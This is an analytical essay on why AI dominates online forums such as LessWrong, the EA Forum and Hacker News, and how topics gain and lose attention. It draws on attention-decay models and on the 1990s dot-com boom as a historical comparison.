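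The team wasn't sure that this was bad. If AI was the most important problem, perhaps a lot of people should be writing about it. But they worried that newcomers with other things to contribute would see nothing but AI and leave, and that AI research depended on habits of reasoning that people learned from the rest of the site.

### The EA Forum and what its members say they care about

The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. The movement's main causes are global health, animal welfare and reducing risks to humanity's survival, including risks from AI. The forum is useful for comparison because surveys have asked people in the movement which cause they put first.

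*EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of every post from 2023, found that AI safety became the most common topic that March and stayed in the lead. Animal welfare still rose from about 7.9 to 13.9 per cent of posts over the year, and global health and development from 9.9 to 14.7 per cent. The topics that shrank were discussions of the movement itself, which had filled the forum after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

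A new leading subject can gain at the expense of the old one while smaller subjects grow. The total number of posts was falling, but animal welfare would have lost posts only if the total had fallen by 43 per cent. Most posts also carry several tags, so one topic's share can rise without another's falling. The analysis does not show whether the two smaller causes were recovering lost ground or gaining because members decide where to donate at the end of the year.

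In a 2024 survey of the movement, 31 per cent of respondents named AI risk as their top cause and 29 per cent named global poverty and health. The gap is much wider on the forum. One newcomer, surprised by the difference, counted at least six AI threads among the 11 on the front page. The count covers only one page on one day, but the voting example would lead one to expect a near tie in priorities to become a majority of the page.

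Besides the effect of voting, people may also write more about subjects on which they can easily form opinions, as *EA EDA* suggests. Almost anybody can have a view about AI, but few members can judge a trial of a nutrition programme. There is also more AI news to react to, and someone who donates to malaria charities every month may feel no need to post about it.

Forum members still debate the causes that get less space. Brooks and colleagues collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and most of 2025, and Brooks had an AI model summarise each month. The March 2025 summary was about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours turning its attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But February's gave equal weight to a funding crisis in global health, and August's picked out a post on frog welfare. These summaries are a model's impressions,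 but the word counts are reliable enough. In July, "nematode" (a tiny worm that lives in soil) was more common on the forum than "existential risk". Brooks guesses that members concerned with animal suffering are becoming more vocal as the movement turns towards AI.

### Readers leave and writers follow the audience

Who leaves the site after a subject takes over the front page may matter more than the voting itself. In the example of 1,000 voters, if a quarter of the 400 who prefer other subjects leave each year and all the AI enthusiasts stay, AI's supporters grow from 60 to 67 per cent of voters after one year and 73 per cent after two, without anyone changing their mind.

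Some readers say they have visited less often or stayed away. In a comment on the LessWrong team's post, one wrote that there was too much AI content to read, so they read almost none of it and visited less. The problem was that most posts cited no earlier work, so they couldn't tell from a skim whether a post said anything new, not that AI bored them. Another, a non-technical reader in a rural area, found the discussion so frightening that they had hidden the AI tag and were close to blocking the site. On Hacker News, the user 3vidence stayed away for months and came back when the mix of topics seemed to have changed.

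These accounts are anecdotes from people who were still around to comment, and those who left for good didn't explain why. Visitor counts wouldn't show how many people AI drove away, because it also attracts newcomers. One longtime LessWrong member replied that they came almost entirely for the AI discussion and only occasionally clicked on anything else. Submissions to Hacker News have grown since 2022, and engagement on the EA Forum fell in 2023 mainly because the arguments over FTX had died down.

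To show that AI drives readers away, researchers would need to follow individual accounts, as Kalashi and colleagues did on Bluesky, and check whether members who used to vote for other subjects became less active after the AI surge than members who had always voted for AI. Hacker News and LessWrong could do this with records they already hold.

Writers have more obvious reasons to switch to the dominant subject. An essay on an unfashionable subject may sink from the list of new posts within the hour, and a writer who sees that happen twice will either choose another subject or publish somewhere else. At LessWrong, money and careers also draw writers toward AI. The site's team most wanted posts on reasoning from people who had used it to accomplish something serious, and observed that those people were increasingly working on AI. They weren't chasing votes, but their move also shifted the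 site toward AI.

Members also still discuss some earlier subjects, but in relation to the dominant one. A member who wrote about programming languages in 2021 may now write about which languages AI handles well. Readers of that post still learn something about programming languages, but people who are tired of AI will skip it.

### What communities have tried

#### Filters and boosts

LessWrong lets each reader raise or lower the rank of any tag on their own front page, or hide it. This works for people who use it, but many never find it. One commenter asked for such a feature and was delighted to learn that it already existed. The filter is also incomplete. One reader who had hidden the AI tag still saw AI in posts that were untagged or mentioned it in passing, and another pointed out that the weekly list of all posts had no such setting.

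Which posts a boost can lift depends on how it is calculated. LessWrong's version added a fixed number of points to a post's karma, its score from votes. A 20-point boost would lift a rationality post with 15 karma above an AI post with 30, but leave it far behind one with 200. The site's staff thought multiplying might be better. Doubling karma helps popular posts most, so a rationality post with 110 would overtake the AI post with 200. But it also pushes posts with negative karma further down, hiding them from readers who had asked for more on that subject. One suggestion was to leave those posts unmultiplied.

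Few readers change their settings, so the default matters more. In January 2023 LessWrong began promoting posts on rationality and on how the world works to everyone who hadn't chosen otherwise. It had already rewritten its introductory pages and begun rotating older essays on the front page. The team hasn't published a comparison of the front page before and after, so it is unknown whether the promotion changed what people read or only the order in which posts appeared.

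Lobsters, another computing forum, makes a similar adjustment in its ranking. Its formula adds a base value to a story's votes and age, which gives certain types of post a head start (Raykar, 2026, *How the Lobsters front page works*). Members can also filter out tags. By one reader's tally in 2026, the most commonly hidden tag was "vibecoding", for software that people have AI write for them, but fewer than 4 per cent of members had hidden it. Either most members don't mind such stories, or they put up with them rather than change their settings.

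#### Moving a subject elsewhere

In early 2023 the EA Forum moved posts about the effective altruism movement itself off the front page and into their own section. Their share of all posts then fell steadily, but the move may not explain the decline, because the scandal that had prompted them was also getting older. Over the whole year, "Community" was still the topic with the most comments. The move probably cleared the front page but did little to stop the arguments.

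LessWrong considered sending AI posts to the Alignment Forum, its sister site for research on making AI do what people intend, but decided against it. The Forum is meant to show a small selection of good work, and everything on it appears on LessWrong anyway. The team also thought a move wouldn't change the fact that many members were thinking about AI.

Hacker News members regularly propose splitting the site. In July 2025, Lerc objected that the person proposing a split always expects to keep the existing site while the others go somewhere new. The objection is a good one, since the community's name and habits belong as much to the AI enthusiasts as to anybody else. It applies less to adding a second tab for AI, because nobody would have to leave, but it would be difficult to decide which stories go there. Of the 30 stories on the page from February 2026, the Waymo model would clearly belong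 in an AI tab, but a secure version of the Python programming language, built for AI to use, interests people who don't care about AI.

Hacker News has no tags that could be used to give a subject its own tab. Its moderator, who posts as dang, wrote in July 2026 that the site had "always resisted" tagging, though he wouldn't rule it out. Some readers have built their own filters. One made a site that uses a language model to check each story and remove those about AI, and he says it usually removes at least half of the first three pages. Such filters help the people who use them, but they don't change the original front page or the votes that produce it.

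#### Penalties and bans

A site can also make a subject less prominent for all its users. In 2013, when the technology press was full of revelations about surveillance by America's National Security Agency, Shirriff found that Hacker News was applying a penalty of 0.4 to any story with "NSA" in its title, which made each vote count as about a third of a vote. A hugely popular story about cutting ties with the agency still reached first place, until a heavier penalty pushed it down. The site later dropped the penalty on "NSA" titles.

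A keyword penalty on "AI" would catch more than the NSA rule did, since the word now appears in about one title in seven. Members could easily evade it by writing "LLM" or "agent" instead, and five AI stories on the February page didn't use the word. Relabelling would then reverse, with people taking AI's name off their work to get it seen.

Some communities restrict text written by AI but not discussion of AI. Hacker News doesn't allow members to post machine-generated text. It has no such rule for the articles they link to, though dang thinks readers mostly discount machine-generated ones. He plans to ask members who flag a story to give a reason, with "because I think it's genai" as one of the choices. This may well improve the quality of what members read, and it would remove some of the stories that lcamtuf counted. But it would do little to reduce the share of stories about AI, since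 an essay about AI written by a person breaks none of these rules.

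## Why attention fades and what renews it

Even a very popular story soon drops off the front page of Hacker News, but AI has been prominent there since 2023 because new AI stories keep replacing the old ones.

Attention to a story or subject fades as the news in it gets old and people who have heard a lot about it become bored. Reporters also find it harder to say anything fresh, and rival events come along.

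### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public interest fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, argued that interest in most American domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. It has five stages:

1. Pre-problem stage. The problem exists and is often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
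2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public notice the problem. People also expect that somebody can solve it fairly quickly.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. A solution turns out to need a lot of money and some sacrifice, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but their owners like having them.
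4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering the second stage.
5. Post-problem stage. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes that the government created to deal with it usually survive, so it still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

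Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are not intrinsically exciting. The economy doesn't meet the first condition because it affects nearly everybody, which may be why it has stayed near the top of Gallup's lists while other problems have risen and fallen.

AI fits the cycle only partly. Attention to job losses from AI could well follow it, since the losses would hurt a minority of workers while many other people enjoyed cheaper services. But AI is also a set of products that people use and enjoy, and it will probably stay exciting as long as new models can do things old ones couldn't.

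Downs based the cycle on his impressions, without any data. Peters and Hogwood looked for it in US federal government records in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted these by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. For example, 61 per cent of the changes in defence came in the 1940s, and 67 per cent of those in the environment came in the 1970s.

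Activity usually stayed higher after the peak than it had been before, by an average of 66 per cent across the five areas that Peters and Hogwood compared. Welfare, for example, had at most 13 per cent of its changes in any decade before its 1960s peak, but 28 per cent in the 1970s. Housing was an exception, with about the same activity per decade before and after its 1940s peak.

This is good evidence that government activity doesn't return to its starting level, but weaker evidence about the public, because an agency can keep reorganising long after voters lose interest. Government activity did peak during or just after the peaks in public concern, though.

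#### When reporters run out of angles

Journalists lose interest much faster than governments do. Salon's *On Haiti, America's short attention span strikes again* (2010) described a study that found *The New York Times* covers a natural disaster heavily for about a week. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who explained that journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events bring them back.

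Attention probably fades partly because finding something new to report takes more work over time. The day after an earthquake, a reporter only has to be there, because the death toll, the rescues and the pictures are all news. Three months later, a new angle might require weeks of work on where the aid money went, and fewer people will read the result. The hundredth article on what a chatbot is has the same problem, but when a new chatbot comes out, a reporter can write about it in an afternoon.

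Hayes also thought that journalists find it hard to tell a compelling story when everybody agrees. Disputes help keep a subject in the news, and AI has had many, over jobs, copyright, safety and which company is ahead.

### How quickly a story loses its novelty

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, measured the loss of novelty on Digg, a website whose members submitted news stories and voted for, or "dugg", the ones they liked. Their model describes how a story's total votes grow from one minute to the next:

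N_t = (1 + r_t · X_t) · N_{t−1}

- N_t is the number of votes the story has after t minutes, which stands in for the number of people who know about it.
- X_t is a random positive number, the proportion by which the story would grow in that minute if it were still completely fresh.
- r_t is the novelty factor. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

If a story has 1,000 votes and would grow by 2 per cent a minute when fresh, it gains 20 votes in the next minute if its novelty, r, is still 1, but only two if r has fallen to 0.1. Popular stories grow faster because more people can pass them on, while the loss of novelty slows all stories.

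Wu and Huberman estimated the novelty factor, r, by following 1,110 stories minute by minute for 24 hours after they reached Digg's front page. The factor fell below 3 per cent of its starting value within three hours. Its decline fitted a curve proportional to e^(−0.4·t^0.4), which drops steeply at first and then more slowly than an ordinary exponential.

They put the half-life at 69 minutes, the time a story takes to use up half of its total novelty, measured as the area under the curve. The more usual half-life, the time r takes to fall to half its value in the first minute, is only about 12 minutes on the same curve. The two differ so much because the curve has a long tail.

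The model also explains why a few stories get far more votes than the rest. A story's vote total grows by a random percentage each minute, so small differences in luck compound. Among nearly 30,000 stories that reached the front page in 2006, the typical one ended with about 700 votes, and the totals followed the lopsided distribution that this kind of growth produces.

#### Novelty or visibility

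A story usually stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, so the 69 minutes may reflect how long it was easy to find as much as how long it seemed new. Wu and Huberman acknowledged that stories got fewer votes as they became both less novel and harder to find, but their novelty factor can't separate the two effects.

*Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) tested whether people on Twitter and Digg responded less to links because the links were old. People are less likely to see a message the further it is from the top of the screen. After allowing for this, the study found no sign that age reduced responses on Twitter. It found no clear sign on Digg either, but the Digg data covered only the day or less before a story reached the front page, which was too short a time to settle the question.

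If visibility matters most, a story loses attention because other stories push it down the page, even though readers who never saw it would still find it interesting. A subject with a steady supply of stories would then have an advantage, since one of them is always near the top.

#### Half-lives elsewhere

Attention lasts longer in some media than in others. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) found that news videos took 4 to 15 hours on average, depending on the country, to get half of their first day's views. Medo and Rozanova also measured how fast attention fell in the three arenas where they tested the effect of hits.

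| Arena | Trace of attention | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Digg | Votes | 69 minutes, by Wu and Huberman's definition |
| Reddit's world news forum | Comments on the biggest posts | 132 minutes |
| Reddit's world news forum | Comments on other posts | 111 minutes |
| BBC Sport | Comments on articles | About 135 minutes |
| YouTube news | Views in the first 24 hours | 4 to 15 hours |
| American cinemas | Weekly takings of a film | About 9 days |

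These figures measure slightly different things, but even the longest is far shorter than the four years since ChatGPT's launch. The biggest posts on Reddit got far more comments than the others but faded only slightly more slowly, so a sensational story doesn't necessarily hold attention for long.

### Topics that rise and fall faster

Popular topics have also been fading faster. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues studied 43 billion tweets from 2013 to 2016 and listed the 50 most used hashtags in each hour. The number of different hashtags that made the list rose from 25,031 in 2013 to 36,703 in 2016. Because the list always had 50 places, the average time a hashtag spent on it fell from 17.5 hours to 11.9.

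Hashtags peaked at about the same level every year, but in later years they rose to that peak more steeply and fell just as steeply. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar changes in phrases from a century of books, four decades of film takings, Google searches and Reddit discussions. They found hardly any such change in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, perhaps because people use these for knowledge and are less swayed by what is popular.

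Their explanation is that people now produce and consume more, so they exhaust each topic sooner. They borrowed a model from biology in which species compete for food, and replaced the species with topics and the food with attention:

dL_i/dt = r_p · L_i · (1 − (r_c/K) · Y_i − c · ΣL_j)

dY_i/dt = L_i − α · Y_i

- L_i is the amount of content about topic i, and r_p is the rate at which people imitate it by producing more.
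- Y_i is the content on the topic that people still remember. It makes the topic boring. The larger r_c is, the faster people consume content and the stronger this effect.
- α is the rate at which people forget.
- ΣL_j is the amount of content on all the other topics, and c is the strength of the competition from them.
- K is a constant that helps to set the upper limit on growth.

A new topic grows quickly at first because people copy one another. As people accumulate memories of its content, they get bored, the growth stops, and newer topics take over. Because people gradually forget, an old topic can come back.

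When r_p and r_c rise together, a topic reaches the same peak sooner and falls from it sooner. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reproduced the changes on Twitter by varying only this shared rate. That is impressive for such a simple model, but a good fit doesn't prove that boredom is the cause.

Under the same equations, it is almost impossible for one topic to stay saturated. Even without rivals, a topic eventually settles at αK/r_c, the level where people forget old content as fast as new content arrives. With the values that fitted Twitter in 2016 (α = 0.005 and r_c = 12), that level is less than a thousandth of the topic's first peak.

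AI has stayed much closer to its peaks than that. This seems more likely to be because the public doesn't treat AI as a single topic than because the model is wrong about boredom. Someone who is sick of reading about chatbots in schools may still want to know why a Chinese company's model has made share prices fall sharply.

### How attention can fall without boredom

A topic can also lose attention when nobody is bored with it. Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned Hilgartner and Bosk's public arenas model into a simulation to show how. In most earlier models, items lose popularity because the researchers add a term that makes them age. This one has no such term. It fixes the arena's total attention at 100 per cent and updates every item's share in steps:

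next share = current share + boost × (change in share at the last step) + a random nudge

The boost represents how strongly ranking software and its users favour whatever is rising. If an item's share would fall below zero, a new item replaces it. The model then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

A story can't keep gaining attention forever, because its gains come from other items, which eventually have little left to lose. Once it starts losing attention, the boost enlarges its losses. Suppose the boost is 2 and a newcomer takes one point from the leading story. The leader loses two more points at the next step, then four, then eight. It has lost 15 points in four steps, and the calculation doesn't include its quality or age.

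A larger boost made the simulated peaks higher and briefer. Castaldo and colleagues call this pattern a "junk news bubble", in which items capture a large share of attention but soon lose it. The items need not be false or bad.

A similar pattern appeared across 60 French YouTube channels, each treated as an arena. Channels where single videos dominated the viewing also tended to have videos that faded quickly. Videos from Sputnik France, a Russian state outlet, often took 20 per cent or more of the channel's views in their best hour but rarely lasted beyond two or three days. Videos from the public radio station France Culture seldom passed 10 per cent, and many kept drawing viewers for most of a week. The channels differ in many other ways, such as how often they publish, so this only illustrates the model.

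Castaldo and colleagues call their model a toy model and deliberately leave out wars, earthquakes and other outside events. They also assume that total attention is fixed, which is a strong assumption because Medo and Rozanova found that hits mostly attract extra attention. Still, the model shows that a preference for rising stories can be enough to bring down a leading one, so falling interest is weak evidence that people are bored.

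Competition reduced the attention that stories got on Digg. Moussaid, Helbing and Theraulaz (2009), in *An individual-based model of collective attention*, examined 37,316 popular stories from July 2007 to June 2008. The more stories appeared within half an hour of a given story, the fewer votes it received, whatever its subject. The timing of a story's release often seemed to matter more than its quality. Two AI stories posted in the same half-hour would therefore compete with each other for votes.

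### Why a subject can outlast its stories

Neither of these simulations includes new events, which keep a subject going after its earlier stories have faded. Crane and Sornette's model does include them. As Castaldo and colleagues describe it in their 2022 review, a YouTube video's views come partly from outside causes and partly from people following earlier viewers, whose influence weakens with time. New outside causes therefore keep the views coming.

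A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that each event in a subject draws E units of attention at first, and that this fades exponentially with a mean lifetime of T days, so that after t days E · e^(−t/T) units are left. Added up over its whole life, the event supplies E × T unit-days of attention. If r such events happen each day, the average level of attention is

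r × E × T

Suppose E is 10 units and T is 15 days, roughly the length of a media storm. Each event then adds 150 unit-days of attention. Spread over 30 days, that averages 5 units if there is one event a month, and the average rises to 50 if there is one every three days.

| One event every | Average level | Just before an event | Just after an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
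| 10 days | 15 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| 3 days | 50 | 45 | 55 |

Each story fades at the same speed whether events come once a month or every three days. With monthly events, attention to the subject almost disappears between them, and a newspaper reader would notice separate stories. With an event every three days, attention never drops below 45 units, and the subject seems to be permanently in the news.

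If the events stop, attention falls by half in about 10 days and to about 5 per cent of its starting level after 45 days (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). A subject that has led the news for years could therefore lose its lead within two months.

#### Where the illustration fails

Fatigue could make each event draw less attention than the one before. If each drew 2 per cent less and one happened every three days, E would halve in about 100 days, and the level of attention would soon halve too. Covid-19 is a possible example. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites studies of the words people used on Twitter, which found that attention to the virus peaked in late January 2020 and then collapsed. Lockdowns soon brought attention back, so a big enough event can overcome fatigue.

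Events also differ enormously in how much attention they draw. Suppose one event in ten draws 90 units and the other nine draw 1 unit each. The average is still about 10, so the formula gives the same level as before. But if the big events stopped, the subject would lose about nine-tenths of its attention, even though only a tenth of its events had gone. The number of AI announcements could therefore stay high while attention to AI collapsed.

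Some attention doesn't depend on events. People who use a chatbot at work every day will go on talking about it even in months without AI news, and institutions sustain attention to a subject, as Peters and Hogwood found. Attention may also fade more slowly than an exponential curve. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the growth of comments slowed roughly in proportion to 1/t, as earlier research had found on Twitter. A quantity that falls as 1/t still has a third of its day-15 value on day 45, compared with about 14 per cent on the exponential curve above.

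The formula also has no upper limit. One event a day would sustain 150 units, which is impossible in an arena with 100 slots. As a subject nears that limit, new events mostly displace older stories about it, and each adds less than the last.

Events and attention also affect each other, because editors cover smaller developments once a subject is popular. If every two reported events lead editors, on average, to cover one more that they would otherwise have ignored, and those extra reports have the same effect, the total number of reported events doubles. The extra coverage lasts only as long as there are events that editors would have covered anyway, and it shrinks as those become rarer.

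#### What decides how long saturation lasts

Even with these complications, only a continuing supply of events can keep a subject near its peak for years. Doubling T, the life of a single story, raises the level of attention as much as doubling r does, but T matters much less for how long that level lasts. If T doubled to 30 days, attention would still fall to 5 per cent of that level within 90 days of the last event.

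When news stories fade faster, a subject needs more events to keep the same level of attention. If the lifetime of news stories shrank as much as the time hashtags spent in Twitter's top 50 did between 2013 and 2016, a subject would need nearly 50% more events.

AI companies control part of the supply of AI news because they time their own launches, but they can't control how much people care. If successive models come to seem much alike, more frequent launches may not make up for smaller audiences. The size of the reaction to each launch is therefore a better sign of whether AI's saturation of public attention is ending than how quickly people forgot the previous launch.

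## The internet boom of the 1990s

In the late 1990s, a steady supply of events kept public attention to the internet near its peak. Start-ups launched websites, sold shares to the public and advertised heavily, mostly with investors' money. When that money ran out in 2000 and 2001, the advertising disappeared, along with many of the magazines that depended on it, but internet use kept growing.

### From take-off to half the peak

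In an article on ZNetwork, the media critic Norman Solomon used the Nexis news archive to count major newspaper articles that mentioned the "information superhighway" and those that mentioned "e-commerce" or "electronic commerce". The first was a popular name for the internet in the mid-1990s, and the second means buying and selling online.

| Year | "Information superhighway" | "E-commerce" or "electronic commerce" |
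|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,562 | 915 |
| 1996 | 2,370 | 1,662 |
| 1997 | 1,314 | 2,812 |
| 1998 | 945 | 6,403 |
| 1999 | 842 | 20,641 |

The first wave of interest must have begun before these figures start, since the press was already using the older phrase thousands of times in 1995. The combined count for the two phrases fell by about a quarter between 1995 and 1997, then grew fivefold over the next two years, so the commercial boom took off in 1998. The earlier decline may not be real, because the count leaves out articles that say only "the internet" or "the web".

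Solomon thought the press had stopped presenting the web as a place to learn and started presenting it as a place to make money. Part of the switch was probably just a change of vocabulary, but the growth in 1998 and 1999 is harder to explain that way. Nexis may have added newspapers over those years, which would inflate the later totals, but the counts for individual papers rose just as steeply. Articles mentioning electronic commerce rose from 52 in 1995 to 731 in 1999 in *The New York Times*, and from 24 to 1,243 in the *Los Angeles Times*.

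Some people already thought the internet was getting too much attention. In October 1999, the technology blog Techdirt linked to an article that asked whether the press was overhyping it. Techdirt's post, *Is The Media Overhyping the Internet?*, pointed out that the article itself added to the coverage.

Solomon's count stops in 1999, so it can't show when newspaper coverage peaked. Advertising is a better guide to the timing. In January 2000, 14 dot-coms (companies that did business mainly through a website) bought commercials during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, at an average of $2.2 million each. They took between a fifth and a quarter of the 61 spots, depending on which companies are counted as dot-coms. One of them, Computer.com, had raised $7 million from investors and spent half of it on its Super Bowl advertising. Office Depot bought the company later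 that year.

*The Industry Standard*, a weekly magazine about internet business, printed 7,558 pages of advertising in 2000, a record for the publishing industry, according to Knowledge at Wharton (2001), a business school's online journal. MediaPost's *The Industry Standard Increases Circulation* (2000) reports 4,163 pages for the first half of the year, 2,405 of them in the second quarter, which leaves 3,395 for the second half. The magazine's advertising therefore almost certainly peaked between April and June 2000, shortly after share prices did.

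Half of that peak is about 1,200 pages a quarter. PBS NewsHour's *Industry Standard to Shut Down* (2001) reports that ad pages fell by more than 75 per cent in the first six months of 2001, which implies fewer than about 1,040 pages over the two quarters. So advertising had dropped below half its peak by March 2001 at the latest, perhaps before the end of 2000.

| Turning point | Best date | How firm |
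|---|---|---|
| First wave of newspaper interest | 1995 or earlier | Loose, because the counts start in 1995 |
| Take-off of the commercial boom | 1998 | Good to within a year |
| Peak of share prices | 24 March 2000 | Exact |
| Peak of newspaper coverage | 1999 or later | Unknown |
| Peak of dot-com advertising | April to June 2000 | Good to the quarter, but from one magazine |
| Advertising at half its peak | October 2000 to March 2001 | Fairly good, from the same magazine |

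By these dates the intense phase lasted about three years, from 1998 to early 2001, but the peak was much shorter. Steve Cohn, who edited a newsletter about the magazine business, told Knowledge at Wharton that the *Standard*'s ad pages in 2001 were still about 17 per cent above their 1999 level, so nearly all of the spike fell within a single year.

Ad pages measure what companies spent to get attention, though, and a company can cancel its advertising in a week. Newspaper coverage probably fell more slowly, but there is no comparable count for 2000 and 2001.

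### Most people were following other news

According to Pew Research Center's *Rising Price of Gas Draws Most Public Interest in 2000* (2000), 61 per cent of Americans surveyed that year followed the price of petrol very closely, more than any other story. The ruling that ordered the break-up of Microsoft was followed very closely by 28 per cent, and AOL's merger with Time Warner, the largest deal of the boom, by 17 per cent, about as many as the mapping of the human genome.

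Interest in technology news was actually lower in 2000 than before the boom. National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2004* (2004), a report by the board that oversees America's main science-funding agency, gives the percentage of Americans who followed each kind of news very closely:

| Kind of news | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 20 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
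| Business and finance | 13 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Crime | 41 | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Health | 34 | 34 | 29 | 26 |
| International affairs | 16 | 16 | 14 | 21 |

Science and technology is a broad category, and a difference of two or three points between surveys may be noise. Still, if the internet had held the general public's attention, the category would have shown more than a small increase in 1998.

Business magazines didn't gain a wider audience during the boom. In Pew Research Center surveys, 5 per cent of Americans regularly read one in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and 4 per cent did in 2002 and 2004. *The Industry Standard* published issues of 300 pages, but its readers came from the same small part of the population. The internet dominated the business press, the stock market and the advertising industry, while most other people kept following petrol prices. Similarly, AI is now a major topic in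 earnings calls but hardly appears in Gallup's lists of national problems.

### Whether coverage drove the share prices

In *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009) tested whether the press was to blame for the bubble. They matched 458 internet companies that had made an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, with 458 companies from other industries. They then read all 171,488 news items published about these companies between 1996 and 2000, about 187 per company, and marked each one as good, neutral or bad news.

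While share prices were rising, news about internet companies was more positive than news about the non-internet companies, and when prices fell it was more negative. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Finance Professor Blog's *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2005), also reported that internet companies got more good, bad and neutral news, during the bubble and after it.

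However, coverage had little effect on prices. Between January 1997 and the market's peak on 24 March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the non-internet shares, and coverage could account for only 2.9 per cent of that difference, or about 48 points.

The earlier version gives some idea of why. Good news about a company tended to raise its return in the next period, but the effect was weaker for internet companies, especially during the bubble. Investors seem to have known that the press was excited and allowed for it. News about internet companies also became more favourable after their shares rose and less favourable after they fell, so some of the press's enthusiasm was a response to the market.

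This careful study covers 171,488 news items, but it measures only news about particular companies. A magazine cover that promised a new economy without naming any company could have lifted all internet shares at once, and the study would not have detected the effect. The result also seems slightly at odds with the large gains that firms made by adding ".com" to their names. Perhaps investors discounted news coverage but not name changes.

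### What the boom crowded out

Nobody seems to have measured what the internet displaced in the way Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured Covid's effect on Swiss climate coverage. The existing evidence is indirect and mostly points to relative crowding out.

The best evidence comes from *The Structure of Economic News* (Bybee, Kelly and colleagues, 2020), which analysed about 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2017. It used software to group words that tend to appear together into 180 topics and to estimate how much of each article belonged to each topic. Broad themes such as technology, markets and government kept a roughly constant share of the newspaper throughout, while the large swings occurred among the narrower topics within them.

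If technology's share of the *Journal* stayed roughly constant during the boom, the internet gained its space mainly from other technology news, which supports the guess that a leading technology takes the most attention from other technologies. A roughly constant share could still have risen temporarily in 1999 and 2000. A business newspaper that always gives technology a certain amount of space may also behave differently from a general one.

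The internet boom may also have crowded out science reporting. The National Science Board cites a 2002 account that most major newspapers had reduced the space they gave to science and the number of specialist science reporters. The timing fits, but newspapers were also losing readers, which gave them another reason to cut specialists. About half of Americans in the mid-1990s had read a paper the previous day, compared with 41 per cent in 2002.

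The fall in interest in crime and health news between 1996 and 2000 looks at first like crowding out too. But interest in technology news fell as well, so the internet as a subject can't have absorbed it. The internet as a medium may have. The proportion of Americans who went online for news at least three days a week rose from 2 to 23 per cent over roughly the same years, and the board notes that some of this time came from network television news. Someone who reads football scores on a website instead of watching the evening bulletin has changed habits without becoming any more interested in the internet. (Nor were these years full of wars. In Pew Research Center's *News Audiences Increasingly Politicized*, the audience that consistently follows politics, business and world affairs was at its smallest in 2000, at 24 per cent, and had recovered to 31 per cent by 2004.)

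Advertising shows the difference between a medium that can add space and one that can't. In July 2000, technology companies spent 70.7 per cent more on American magazine advertising than a year earlier and car makers spent 15.3 per cent less, according to MediaPost's *Ad Revenue and Pages Continue to Grow* (2000). But ten of the 13 main categories of advertiser increased their spending, and the total number of ad pages grew by 15.3 per cent. Pew Research Center (2007) reports that ad pages had grown by about 5 per cent a year during the 1990s, which adds up to roughly 60 per cent over the decade. A Super Bowl broadcast has a more or less fixed number of spots, so the dot-coms that bought 14 of them took places from other advertisers.

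A year later, in August 2001, car makers were spending more on magazine advertising again, and technology was not among the seven categories that grew, according to WhatTheyThink's *MPA Says Ad Pages Continue to Feel Effects of Chilly Economy* (2001). This compares single months, and car makers' spending also varies for other reasons, so it is only weak evidence that older advertisers returned when the dot-coms left.

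Companies in unfashionable industries got less notice even after the crash. When Google went public in 2004, two other companies had already raised more money that year with far less attention, according to Techdirt's *Techs Get Unfair IPO Treatment From The Media*.

### What ended the saturation

#### The money

Share prices fell from late March 2000, and investors became reluctant to put more money into dot-coms. Many of these companies had no other way to pay for advertising, so they stopped buying it.

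Advertising also determined how much journalism the magazines published. American postal rules gave lower rates to magazines that carried a substantial amount of editorial content. Jimmy Guterman, who edited one of the *Standard*'s newsletters, told Knowledge at Wharton that a magazine that accepted every advertisement therefore had to hire more staff to write articles to run between them. During the boom, dot-com advertising paid for extra pages about dot-coms. When the advertising stopped, the magazines cut those pages and the jobs of the people who filled them.

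The *Standard*'s issues shrank from more than 350 pages to about 80 (4ni, *Dot.com publisher suspends publication*, 2001). Its advertising revenue fell from $12 million in July 2000 to about $2.6 million in July 2001 (Liu, *Industry Standard to Shut Down, Source Says*, 2001). The magazine closed that August, at three years old. Jonathan Weber, its editor-in-chief, blamed a "cost structure we could not support", and the leases alone reportedly came to more than $60 million.

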